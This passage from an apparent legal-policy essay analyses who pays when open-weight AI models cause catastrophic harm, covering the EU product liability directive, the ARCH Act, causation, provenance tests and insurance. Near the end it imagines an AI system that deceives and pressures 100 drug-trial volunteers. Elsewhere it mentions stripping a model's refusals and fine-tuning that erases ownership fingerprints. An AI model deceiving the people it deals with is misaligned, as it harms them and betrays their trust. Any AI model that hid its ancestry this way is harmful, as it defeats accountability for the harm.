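If A is in Beijing, it can still be liable, but a European victim may find it hard to collect. The directive therefore lets victims also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the Union. If there is neither, they can claim against a fulfilment service provider, a business that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch. A distributor becomes liable if it does not identify one of these companies or its own supplier within a month. In Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* (2024), Alexander Kennedy of the law firm Clifford Chance says the aim is to ensure that some business in the EU can always be held liable.

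That aim is harder to achieve for a file that anyone can download directly from its developer. Nobody warehouses or ships it, so there is no fulfilment service provider, and there may be no importer. The AI Act requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative in it, but exempts open models that pose no systemic risk. A site such as Hugging Face is probably not liable merely for hosting the weights. The directive makes an online marketplace liable as a distributor only if it lets consumers make contracts with traders and leads them to think that it, or a trader under its control, is the supplier. Even then, the marketplace can avoid liability by naming a suitable company in time.

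If C is a European company, the victims can sue it without finding anyone in Beijing. If C is also outside the EU, they can sue whoever imported its software. Wagner notes that suing a domestic defendant helps only to the extent that it can pay, and a small importer of grid software might have even less money than C.

The directive applies only to products supplied on the EU market, so it does not cover a product that its buyer purchased elsewhere and brought into the Union. A developer whose licence excluded European users could therefore argue that it had never supplied the EU market, although C would remain liable for a product it sold there.

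### What the directive covers in a catastrophe

Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) warns that the ban on national caps could leave companies with very large bills, especially because specialised law firms can combine many small claims. Wagner supports the change and is surprised that industry and insurers, which had fought for a cap in the 1980s, did not resist its removal.

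Unlimited liability does not help victims when the defendant has little money. The directive lets member states set up schemes to compensate victims when the defendant is insolvent, preferably without public money, but does not require them to. It also does not require manufacturers to carry insurance, so it has nothing like the fund that American nuclear operators must provide.

The directive also does not cover many losses, including $1.1 billion of the blackout's $1.4 billion in property damage, because that part is damage to business property. A farmer could claim for a van that he also uses for family trips, but a factory could not claim for its machines. The directive also excludes pure economic loss, such as an undamaged shop's lost sales.

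Wagner thinks the exclusion of business property has no good justification. He imagines a defective bicycle that veers off course and makes a private car collide with a car used by a business. The private car's owner can claim under the directive, but the other owner has to rely on national law, even though the bicycle's manufacturer did the same thing to both.

Member states can remove this difference. *Moteurs Leroy Somer contre Dalkia France*, decided by the European Court of Justice in 2009, concerned a fire caused by a defective machine at a hospital in Lyon. French law let the victim recover for damage to professional property by proving only the damage, the defect and the link between them. The manufacturer argued that the 1985 directive ruled this out, but the court disagreed. Agence Europe's *Manufacturer liability for defective products can be extended* describes the decision as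 allowing France to go further than the directive. Wagner believes member states can do the same under the new directive, because its ban on different rules covers only the protection of consumers and other natural persons.

### The blackout with A inside and outside the exemption

Suppose the total loss is $2 billion, as before, with $600 million for the 120 deaths. European courts usually award much less than $5 million for a death, but keeping that figure makes the comparison easier. The directive covers at most $900 million of the loss, with $600 million for the deaths and $300 million for private property. Suppose also that all three companies are in the EU, A can pay in full, B has no money, and C has $100 million including its insurance.

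If the blackout results from a flaw in A's weights and A released them to promote its paid hosting, the victims can collect $100 million from C and $800 million from A. If A is a university that qualifies for the exemption, the victims can collect only the $100 million from C. The table also shows what happens in a country that extends the same rules to business property.

| Cause of the blackout | A's status | Business property covered? | A pays | C pays | Unpaid losses |
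|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in A's weights | Commercial | No | $0.8bn | $0.1bn | $1.1bn |
| Flaw in A's weights | Commercial | Yes | $1.9bn | $0.1bn | $0 |
| Flaw in A's weights | Exempt | No | $0 | $0.1bn | $1.9bn |
| Flaw in A's weights | Exempt | Yes | $0 | $0.1bn | $1.9bn |
| C's old readings | Either | Either | $0 | $0.1bn | $1.9bn |

The unpaid losses are those that nobody has to cover unless the victim proves fault. Victims could try to recover some of them by proving that A or C was negligent under national law.

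Covering business property could even leave the families with less money when A is exempt. If only private victims can claim, they share C's $100 million. If businesses can also claim and everyone receives the same proportion of what they are owed, the private victims hold $900 million of the $2 billion in claims and get only $45 million.

### Could a member state add its own rule for catastrophes?

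A member state dissatisfied with these results might want to make developers strictly liable for catastrophic AI harm. Article 3 of the directive rules out stricter national product liability, but Article 2(4)(b) allows liability on grounds other than a defect.

The Court of Justice made a similar distinction under the old directive in *González Sánchez* (2002), a case about a patient who had caught hepatitis C from a blood transfusion. Spain could keep liability for fault, but not a general system of product liability that had the same basis as the directive and was more generous to claimants. By this reasoning, a member state could not extend manufacturers' liability for defective AI models beyond ten years in cases where 100 people die, because the claim would still be based on a defect.

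A law modelled on the ARCH Act has a better chance of surviving, because it would not require a defect. A government could argue that liability rests on the dangerous activity of developing and releasing a frontier model. Recital 9 supports this argument by listing strict liability for harm from genetically modified organisms among the national rules that survive. A developer would answer that the law still makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by its product, and only removes the directive's requirement that victims prove a defect. Wagner admits that the distinction between liability for a defective product and liability for wrongly marketing one can look like hair-splitting, though he considers it unavoidable. A strict liability law could not rely on wrongful conduct, so its separate basis would be less secure than that of negligence. The law would probably survive if its drafters tied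 it clearly to the activity, but only the Court of Justice could settle the question.

Making the operator of an AI system liable would be legally safer. Recital 9's example concerns operators, and the European Court of Justice's *Dutrueux* (2011) dealt with a French rule that made public hospitals compensate patients even when the hospitals were not at fault. A defective heated mattress had burned a boy during surgery. The court let France keep the rule because the hospital had used the mattress, not manufactured it, provided that claims against the manufacturer remained possible. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators, meaning those in control of AI systems, but the Commission chose to reform product liability instead. In the blackout, operator liability would probably fall on the company running the grid. It would fall on Laboratory A only if A ran the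 system itself.

The directive offers a narrower option that avoids this dispute. A member state may remove the development-risk defence for specific categories of products if the change is proportionate and serves a public interest. The state must notify the Commission and wait up to six months for an opinion. A government could remove the defence for frontier AI models, and might argue that limiting the change to catastrophes makes it more proportionate. Victims would still have to prove a defect, and an exempt developer would still owe nothing under the directive.

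A member state could not copy the Illinois bill that protects developers from liability for catastrophes, at least for claims under the directive. Article 15 bars national law from limiting or excluding a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. A government could shield developers from negligence claims, which the directive leaves to national law, but the families of people killed by a defective model could still sue its commercial developer under the directive.

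## Can a victim prove that a released model caused the harm?

The blackout's victims can collect from Laboratory A only if they can prove what caused the blackout. They may have to show that the model was A's or derived from one of A's, that the harm would not have happened without the model, that a defect or careless act caused the harm, and that the harm was foreseeable enough for A to be legally responsible.

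| What the victim must show | Negligence | American product liability | ARCH Act | European directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model was involved | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No harm without the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What made the difference | A careless act | A defect | Nothing further | A defect, which courts sometimes presume |
| Foreseeable harm | Yes | Yes | Yes, in some form | Mostly left to national law |

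The ARCH Act removes only the need to prove a defect or carelessness, which the Future of Life Institute calls an "impossible burden" for victims. With a published model, some of the most important evidence may be on a stranger's computer, and strict liability does not make that evidence easier to find.

### Which model was involved?

The developer of a closed model can look up who sent a request and when, but the developer of a published model has no such log because the model runs on the user's own machine. A's download page may show that somebody took a copy, but not what they did with it, and it does not show people who got their copies from Laboratory B. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges that misuse is difficult to monitor after release, as Özcan and colleagues note, and puts more weight on safeguards before release.

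The missing records would hardly matter if Company C's software caused the blackout by accident. The victims would know whose product failed, and a court could order C to hand over its logs and its copy of the model. Experts could then give that copy the same grid readings and see whether it shuts down the wrong line again, although random settings or different hardware might change the result. With a closed model, the experts would need the developer's help, and the developer might have retired the version involved.

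Suppose an unknown attacker causes the blackout using a model on his own computer. Investigators may find malicious code on the grid's machines and a deceptive email to one of its engineers, but both may contain no trace of the model that wrote them.

### Testing a model's ancestry

If investigators can query a suspect model, they can test whether it descends from A's. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave a suspect model and its possible parent the same short prompts and counted how often both produced the same next token. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the researchers also compared the suspect with several unrelated models. They reported a match only if the suspect agreed with the possible parent significantly more often than with any of the unrelated models.

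The researchers tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. Between 90% and 95% of the matches they reported were correct, and they found 80% to 90% of the true matches. But the largest of these models had 4 billion weights, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) instead used multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently got wrong in a way that few unrelated models did. A teacher might detect copying in the same way, from mistakes two students share. In a demonstration with 40 such questions, a related model gave the original's answer 39 times and an unrelated one 10 times. Across 770 pairs of models, the method detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a setting that wrongly matched 1% of the unrelated ones.

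That error rate is low enough to be useful if the police already have reason to suspect A's model. It is less reassuring if they compare the attacker's model with every model they can find, because they should expect about two false matches among 200 unrelated models.

Both methods assume that nobody has altered the model to defeat the test. Nikolić and colleagues also warn that heavy fine-tuning can hide a model's ancestry and that models trained on similar data can look related when they are not.

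Investigators who have the suspect model's weights can compare them directly with the released model's, but some comparison methods are less reliable after a model has been modified. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested several methods on altered versions of a Llama 2 model. Two methods based on the weights gave clearly lower similarity scores after some fine-tuning, and one of them found almost no similarity after part of the weights was removed. Two other methods gave stable scores after the same removal. In court, each side could therefore hire an expert who prefers a different method.

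A developer can also plant a hidden fingerprint before release, for example by training the model to give a particular reply to a secret phrase. The evidence on whether these fingerprints last is mixed. *KinGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning entirely erased one earlier type and that merging the model with another quickly erased two earlier types, while its own type survived. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most fingerprints survived fine-tuning on two datasets. Each paper tested its own method, so independent tests would be more convincing. A developer worried about lawsuits also has little reason to plant a fingerprint that could connect it to a disaster, so legislators who want fingerprints would probably have to require them.

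These methods help only if the police find the attacker's computer. The police may then be able to show that he had a copy of A's model, but they would still need saved prompts or other records to show that he used it in the attack.

### Would the harm have happened anyway?

Even if it is certain that the attacker used A's model, A could argue that the attacker would have succeeded with another model, a search engine or a hired hacker. In an American civil case, victims normally have to show that the harm would more likely than not have been avoided without A's contribution.

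Researchers who study open release make a similar comparison when they assess marginal risk, which is the danger that a release adds to what closed models and older technology already make possible. NTIA used this approach in its 2024 report and found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time.

OpenAI tried to measure the added risk of gpt-oss directly by comparing malicious versions of it, made for biology and hacking, with other open models and with o3, a closed model it already offered. The malicious versions performed worse than o3 and may have been slightly better at biology than the existing open models. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than the one with open models, because o3 ran on OpenAI's servers, where the company could refuse requests and close accounts.

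Other tests measure what a model can do but not what its release adds. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes into working attacks, but a court cannot determine from this finding whether a particular criminal could have done the same with a rival's model. Moonshot's cybersecurity figures have the same limitation because they compare two versions of its own model.

The answer also depends on when the harm occurs. A model that is unusually capable at its release in 2027 may have dozens of equals by 2030. A's argument that the attacker could have used another model therefore gets stronger over time, even though A's model is no safer than before.

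Even a reliable estimate of the added risk might not prove that A's release caused a particular attack. Suppose the chance of such an attack in a given year is 2% without A's release and 3% with it. If an attack happens, there is only a one-in-three chance that the release caused it. If the release had raised the risk to 5%, the chance would be 60%, which is more likely than not. Some American courts have reasoned this way about drugs and chemicals, asking whether exposure at least doubled the risk of a disease.

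A court might be reluctant to let A escape liability on the grounds that somebody else would have supplied a similar model. Every laboratory could use the same excuse, and the victims would get nothing. Accidents raise this problem less often, because another model would probably not have made the same mistake at the same moment.

### Did the defect or carelessness make the difference?

According to Lawfare, courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence that a developer was careless, and a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence. But victims must also show that the carelessness caused the harm. If A skipped a test that would not have revealed the row-swapping flaw, the victims cannot win a negligence claim over the missing test.

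Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for AI developers, thinks this requirement will defeat many claims, because nobody can trace an error through a model's inner workings to a missing test. Ramakrishnan replies that courts are often less strict about proof of causation when the defendant was clearly careless. For example, if a manufacturer fails to give a warning, some courts presume the injured person would have followed one.

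In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital had told a patient to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Nobody could be sure that the extra dose, rather than the drug itself, had caused it. The appeals court held that if an act is careless because it increases the chance of a certain type of accident, and that accident happens, a court may infer that the carelessness caused it. Ramakrishnan also cites *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), in which a captain did not try to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. The shipowner had to pay full damages even though a rescue attempt might well have failed.

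These cases would help the victims of C's software more than the victims of the unknown attacker. The courts knew which drug the patient had taken and which captain had failed to turn back, and they were lenient about proof that the carelessness mattered. That leniency does not help a victim prove whose model an attacker used, although Ramakrishnan expects it to help when it is unclear whether a known model made a cyberattack possible.

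### When someone commits a crime with the model

A developer may argue that a criminal's deliberate act relieves it of responsibility for the harm. American courts accept this argument in some cases, but generally not when the defendant's conduct was careless because it created the risk of that crime. Section 449 of the Restatement of 1965 states this exception. For example, a hotel that leaves a broken lock on a guest's door cannot avoid liability by arguing that the person who came in was a burglar.

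*Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998) reached the opposite result. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued companies over the fertiliser they believed the bombers had used. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims, holding that the bombing was an unforeseeable crime and that the crime, not the sale of fertiliser, was the legal cause of the injuries.

The Florida Supreme Court took a stricter view of a more dangerous material, anthrax, in *United States v. Stevens*. It held that a laboratory has a duty to guard such material against theft and misuse. The widow of Robert Stevens, a photo editor who died of anthrax in 2001, had sued the federal government and a private laboratory. The court did not decide whether the defendants had been careless or whether the anthrax was theirs. The FBI later used genetic mutations to trace the spores to a flask at an army laboratory, but a National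 Academies panel found that the science alone could not prove the source.

Nearly all users of a general-purpose model have lawful purposes, as users of fertiliser do, but the model may resemble anthrax in the damage that one criminal can do with it. Ramakrishnan reads the cases as most favourable to victims when the defendant possessed something dangerous, a thief took it, and the resulting harm was severe and highly foreseeable. No thief is involved when A publishes its weights. The victims could argue that deliberately giving a dangerous model to everyone is worse than failing to lock it up. A could answer that open models, unlike unsecured anthrax, benefit the public.

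The argument about criminals would be much weaker under the European directive, because a third party's act does not reduce liability for a defective product.

### Warnings and safety tests as evidence

Published warnings make it harder for a developer to claim that it could not have foreseen a crime. According to Özcan and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which drew on experts from 30 countries, found broad agreement that future models would probably give people of average expertise significant help in creating pathogens or automating cyberattacks. The developer could reply that this was a prediction about future models in general, and that it had no reason to think its own model was that capable.

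A test of a modified version is more specific. Suppose A removes the refusals from its own model, finds that the model can plan an attack on a power grid, and publishes the weights anyway. A could hardly call such an attack unforeseeable. If a thorough test finds little danger, A can use the result to show that it took care and had no reason to expect the attack. A weak test would help A much less.

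Ramakrishnan worries that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from testing at all. Test results can help victims prove causation, and they can show that the developer knew of a danger, which may lead to punitive damages. He thinks strict liability would discourage testing even more, because a company that must pay regardless of how careful it was has more to lose from evidence that its model can cause harm.

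The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would give developers a reason to test whether fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. If a developer might release the weights, a court would have to consider whether it had done this testing when deciding if the model is defective. The ARCH Act has no such factor, but its clause on open weights depends on what harm was "reasonably foreseeable", so ignorance would not necessarily protect a developer.

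### Does the law reward releases that leave less evidence?

Ramakrishnan also argues that rules on causation can give developers a financial reason to publish a model, even when this is riskier than running it on their own servers. If someone uses a published model in a cyberattack, the victims will often find it harder to identify the model than if the developer had hosted it. He argues that negligence also gives developers a reason against publishing, which strict liability does not, because a jury may find them careless for choosing the riskier release without a good reason.

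To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an attack would cause $1 billion in damage, and publishing the weights doubles the chance of an attack but makes the model much harder to identify. Also suppose that, if the victims identify the model, a jury would find the developer careless 20% of the time for a closed release and 50% of the time for an open one.

| | Closed release | Open release |
|---|---|---|
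| Chance of an attack | 2% | 4% |
| Chance that victims identify the model | 90% | 30% |
| Expected harm | $20m | $40m |
| Developer's expected payment under strict liability | $18m | $12m |
| Developer's expected payment under negligence | $3.6m | $6m |

Strict liability makes the open release $6 million cheaper for the developer, even though the release doubles the expected harm, while negligence makes it $2.4 million more expensive.

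The result depends on the figures. Under negligence, the open release costs the developer more only if a jury is at least one and a half times as likely to find the developer careless when it releases openly. If the chance of that finding were 25% instead of 50%, the developer would expect to pay $3 million for the open release, and publishing would save it money under negligence too. Juries might well be that lenient if the developer could point to large public benefits.

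Strict liability does not always favour publication either. If publishing raised the chance of an attack to 8%, the developer's expected payment would be $24 million, more than for the closed release. The incentive is perverse only when publication cuts the chance of identification by a larger factor than it raises the risk of an attack. In the table, publication divides the chance of identification by three but doubles the risk. Such a gap is plausible for anonymous attacks but much less plausible for accidents involving commercial products, because the seller usually has the model and some records. Ramakrishnan's argument is therefore a good reason for caution about strict liability for misuse, but a weaker objection to strict liability for failures like C's.

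He adds, more tentatively, that judges might become stricter about causation if victims no longer had to prove carelessness. A victim suing under the ARCH Act might then want to prove carelessness anyway, to persuade the judge to be lenient about the missing evidence.

Arnold describes a similar incentive in security rules. If the law penalises a developer when thieves steal its weights but does not restrict publication, the developer can avoid the penalty by publishing the weights, because there is then nothing left to steal.

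### Market-share liability

American courts have sometimes let victims recover damages without identifying the maker of the product that hurt them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell blamed a tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made the drug, and decades later she could not find out which one had supplied her mother. The California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each company would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the drug her mother took.

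If this rule applied to models, a developer would get much less protection from having no usage logs. Suppose an attacker caused $100 million in damage using one of three published models, which account for 50%, 30% and 20% of relevant downloads. The developers would pay $50 million, $30 million and $20 million.

But every company had made DES to the same formula, so market share was a fair measure of the risk each had created. AI models differ greatly, and if criminals strongly prefer the third model, its developer might be responsible for 80% of attacks while paying 20% of the damages. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because a company may download a model once and run it on thousands of machines, while a hobbyist may download it and never run it.

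New York's highest court rejected market-share liability for handguns in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), partly because guns are not interchangeable and their makers' marketing practices created different levels of risk. Courts would probably have the same difficulty applying market-share liability to models from different laboratories.

Victims might not need market shares when all the possible models have a common ancestor. If the police know that the attacker used one of twelve derivatives of A's model, but not which one, the victims could still show that A's weights were involved. Ancestry tests might be enough to show this even if they could not tell closely related versions apart. The victims could still lose a negligence or product liability claim if the danger came from a change found in only one of the twelve.

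### Missing records under the product liability bill

The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill instead lets a court hold missing logs and test results against the developer. The court can do this only when weighing the bill's factors for whether a model is defective, such as how well the developer tested it or monitored its use. It cannot assume from the missing records that the attacker used A's model.

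The rule could still make publishing less attractive, because a developer without logs would have a harder time defending itself once victims had identified its model. But it would not help victims who could not identify the model, so developers would keep most of the advantage of leaving no evidence.

### European disclosure duties and presumptions

The European Union's new *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) gives victims more help with evidence. Under Article 9, a victim who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its records and present them in a form that the victim can understand. Courts must keep disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that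 the product was defective.

This works well against C, which has the software and probably the logs. A must disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". It cannot hand over records of what happened on someone else's computer, and failing to do so does not trigger the presumption. If A is exempt because it released the model non-commercially, it is not a defendant under the directive, and national law decides whether the victims can demand its training records and test results.

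Courts must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the type of harm the victim suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. The first condition can cover a product that lacks legally required logging, so the victims could benefit from this presumption if the AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems apply to C's grid software and C ignored them. The Act does not require a downloaded model to send information back to A.

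Once victims establish a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage. Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Victims then have to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and victims do not have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

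In the accidental blackout, the victims could use C's logs to show that the software shut down the wrong line, and C would probably have to prove that the software was not defective. Suing A would be harder, because the failure could have come from C's code. The victims might only need to show that a flaw in A's weights was likely, for example by replaying the same readings through A's original model.

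The presumptions help much less when the model used in an attack is unidentified. A victim cannot easily call the attack a malfunction during foreseeable use, because the recitals limit such use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The victim could try the presumption for difficult cases, arguing that the link between defect and damage includes whose model was used, so it should be enough to show that the model was likely the defendant's. The wording may allow this, since technical and scientific complexity are only its main examples of difficulty. But a court could reasonably answer that the case is difficult because the attacker is missing, rather than because the product is complicated.

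## Would conditional liability make releases safer, or only rarer?

A developer that expects to pay for a catastrophe can make the model safer before publishing the weights, or it can keep the weights private. Supporters of strict liability want to influence both decisions, while critics fear that it would prevent useful releases. The effect also depends on the developer's wealth, because a developer cannot lose more than it owns.

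### Risks that care cannot remove

A developer earns the revenue from a powerful model, but much of the risk falls on strangers. Economists call this a negative externality, and the textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the cost pay for it. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) compares AI with climate change. A government can tax carbon dioxide because it can estimate the damage from an extra ton, but nobody can easily put such a price on a training run. Weil would make the developer pay after harm occurs. He expects harm from AI to be easier to trace to a particular company than harm from carbon dioxide, but that is less true of open-weight models.

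Customers who dislike a product's risks can buy a different one, but Weil (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Liability* that people outside the market have no such influence. The blackout's victims, for example, may never have heard of Laboratory A.

Strict liability matters most for the danger that remains after a developer has taken every known precaution. Suppose developer A has taken them all and expects to earn $30 million from publishing its weights, but the release still carries $50 million of expected catastrophic harm. If negligence liability depends only on whether A was careful, A owes nothing and publishes. Under strict liability, A expects to lose $20 million, so it keeps the weights private until it finds a way to make the model safer. *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, 2023) used similar reasoning to recommend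 strict liability for general-purpose AI in Europe.

Weil expects courts to judge negligence narrowly. After a driver hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Likewise, a court would probably check only whether an AI developer had followed established safety practices, so a developer that had followed them would have little reason to invent better ones.

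Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find a company careless for releasing a product at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a diet-drug case, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

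A general-purpose model will rarely be too harmful for anyone to use, so the drug case is of limited help to victims. But a court may find it easier to judge the publication of weights than the development of AI in general, because A had the obvious alternative of running the model on its own servers. Weil's criticism of negligence is therefore weaker for open releases than for closed ones.

### Benefits that the developer does not collect

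Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm from a release when it collects only part of the benefit. The gap can be especially wide for open weights, which hospitals, researchers and rival companies can use without paying. In the example above, A earns $30 million and the expected harm is $50 million. Whether the release is worthwhile depends on its value to everyone else:

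| Benefit to others | Net effect of publishing on society | A's choice under negligence, if courts examine only its care | A's choice under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | Loss of $15m | Publishes | Keeps weights private |
| $200m | Gain of $180m | Publishes | Keeps weights private |

Each rule gets one case wrong, because A's decision does not depend on the benefit to others under either of them.

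Weil would address this with grants, tax credits or prizes for beneficial AI. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change a developer's decisions about particular abilities. Suppose a user asks for code that most people would use harmlessly but a few would use to hurt someone. A developer that must pay for every misuse has a reason to make the model refuse, no matter how large its annual grant is.

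A subsidy could be a better way to encourage publication, because a government could pay it only if the developer released the weights. In the example, any grant above $20 million would change A's decision. But officials would need to know which releases were worth $200 million to the public and which were worth $5 million, and this would be very hard to estimate because general-purpose models have so many uses. The ARCH Act offers no such grant.

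In *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024), Weil acknowledges that the bill might substantially inhibit open-source development, but considers this justified for models that could do enormous damage in the wrong hands. He also argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will still invest in it even if they have to pay for the harm it causes. This argument is more convincing for a company that charges for its model than for one that gives it away.

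Because of the catastrophe threshold, Ramakrishnan's objection applies to the ARCH Act only where harms are very large. He thinks strict liability would be excessive if a model taught a beginner to code well enough to steal from a crypto wallet, or if a medical chatbot suggested a plausible but wrong diagnosis and the patient died. The Act would normally leave both cases to ordinary law.

He also argues that a model can be worth releasing even if it has a very dangerous ability. Once many models can break into computers, publishing another may help defenders more than attackers. The ARCH Act would make the developer pay for a catastrophic attack and give it no credit for attacks the model helped prevent.

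### A developer that cannot pay

Suppose a $10 million precaution would halve a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss. It would reduce the expected loss from $100 million to $50 million, so society would save five times what the precaution costs. But A has only $1.5 billion in assets and would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the full loss.

Under strict liability, A expects to lose 1% of $1.5 billion, or $15 million, without the precaution and $7.5 million with it. The precaution costs $10 million and saves only $7.5 million, so A doesn't take it. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens. The precaution then removes the full $15 million of expected liability, so A takes it.

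The ARCH Act would put A in the first position, because a $10 billion loss is far above the threshold. The Act preserves negligence claims, but they would not restore A's incentive to take the precaution, since strict liability would bankrupt it anyway. Under the Illinois immunity bill, a developer that had met the conditions and was not reckless would owe nothing whether or not it took the precaution.

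Ramakrishnan thinks the difference between strict liability and negligence also affects what a company's lawyers can tell its executives. Under negligence, they can say that careful testing may save the company from bankruptcy. Under strict liability, they cannot make that argument, because the company would owe the same amount however careful it had been.

The advantage of negligence depends on courts reliably telling careful developers from careless ones, which may be difficult with a new technology. The table shows what the $10 million precaution is worth to A when courts make mistakes:

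| Chance that A is liable for a catastrophe without the precaution | Chance that A is liable with the precaution | Expected saving for A | Does A take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $15m | Yes |
| 90% | 30% | $11.25m | Yes |
| 80% | 40% | $9m | No |
| 30% | 0% | $4.5m | No |
| 100% (strict liability) | 100% | $7.5m | No |

A would take the precaution only if courts caught a careless developer more than two-thirds of the time, even if they never blamed a careful one. If they caught a careless developer less than half the time, negligence would give A a weaker incentive than strict liability does. At the 30% chance of success assumed earlier for ordinary claims, the precaution would be worth only $4.5 million to A.

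Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the incentive depends on how closely courts track the reduction in risk. He also gives a larger example, in which a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose between three safety regimes. The last two columns below add the cost of each regime to the expected harm or the developer's expected payment:

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total expected cost to society | Developer's expected cost if liable |
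|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000m | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2,010m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m |

Society would want the comprehensive regime, but a developer under strict liability would choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced or comprehensive regime. The figures support him on the advanced regime. If courts accept it as reasonable care, the developer's total cost is $50 million, less than the $60 million it expects to pay under the basic regime.

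They do not support him on the comprehensive regime, which costs $200 million, twice what the developer would expect to lose by doing nothing. If courts required it, the developer would save money by adopting the basic regime and risking bankruptcy. Negligence liability can therefore lead a company with limited assets to take fairly cheap precautions, but not very expensive ones.

A's limited assets also affect whether it publishes. Suppose again that publishing would earn $30 million and that the developer faces a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss. Under strict liability, even after spending $10 million on the precaution, a laboratory with $20 billion would expect to pay $50 million in damages, so it would keep the weights private. A, with $1.5 billion, would expect to pay only $15 million without the precaution, so it would skip the precaution and publish. Strict liability would therefore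 stop the laboratory that could compensate the victims from publishing, without making A's release any safer.

### Compulsory insurance and industry pools

Weil would address the insolvency problem partly through compulsory liability insurance, requiring more cover for models with more potential for danger. If A had to buy $10 billion of cover, an insurer that charged exactly the expected loss would ask for $100 million without the precaution and $50 million with it. A would then spend $10 million on the precaution to save $50 million in premiums. Weil also sees the insurer as a more cautious decision-maker, because a developer could release the model only if it obtained affordable cover or enough capital from its investors to replace it.

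This works only if the insurer can tell how much the precaution reduces the risk. If the insurer charged the same premium either way, A would have no financial reason to take the precaution, because somebody else would pay for the catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires from many years of claims, but they have no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

Some insurers have become wary of much smaller AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. If Company C's policy contained such a clause, the policy might not cover the blackout. Specialist cover also exists, and the German reinsurer Munich Re has insured businesses against poorly performing AI since 2018, but that is very different from providing $10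 billion for a catastrophe.

Open weights would be especially hard to insure because a developer cannot end the risk once it has published them. With a hosted model, an insurer can review the risk each year and refuse to renew, and the developer can then shut the model down. Under the ARCH Act's five-year clause, an insurer might have to set the price for the whole period before release, when it knows least about how people will use the model. Legislators would also need to exempt insurance from the Act's ban on indemnities.

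Developers could instead share the cost through a pool, as American nuclear operators do. Suppose ten laboratories, including A, agree to divide the $10 billion equally. Victims would receive full compensation, but A would pay only $1 billion. The precaution would then save A $5 million, less than the $7.5 million it would save without a pool.

The other nine laboratories would save $45 million between them, so they would have good reason to make the precaution a condition of membership. They would need to inspect A's work to enforce that condition. If most of them sold access to closed models, A might reasonably worry that they would use the pool's rules to keep an open competitor out.

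Weil opposes copying the Price-Anderson Act because it caps what the nuclear industry can owe. He thinks regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but that nobody knows how to do so for AI systems of any level of ability. He wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Insurance could not cover every possible catastrophe, so Weil would also let courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system assigned to recruit volunteers for a trial of a risky drug. It deceives and pressures 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so the court would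 add $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million per victim.

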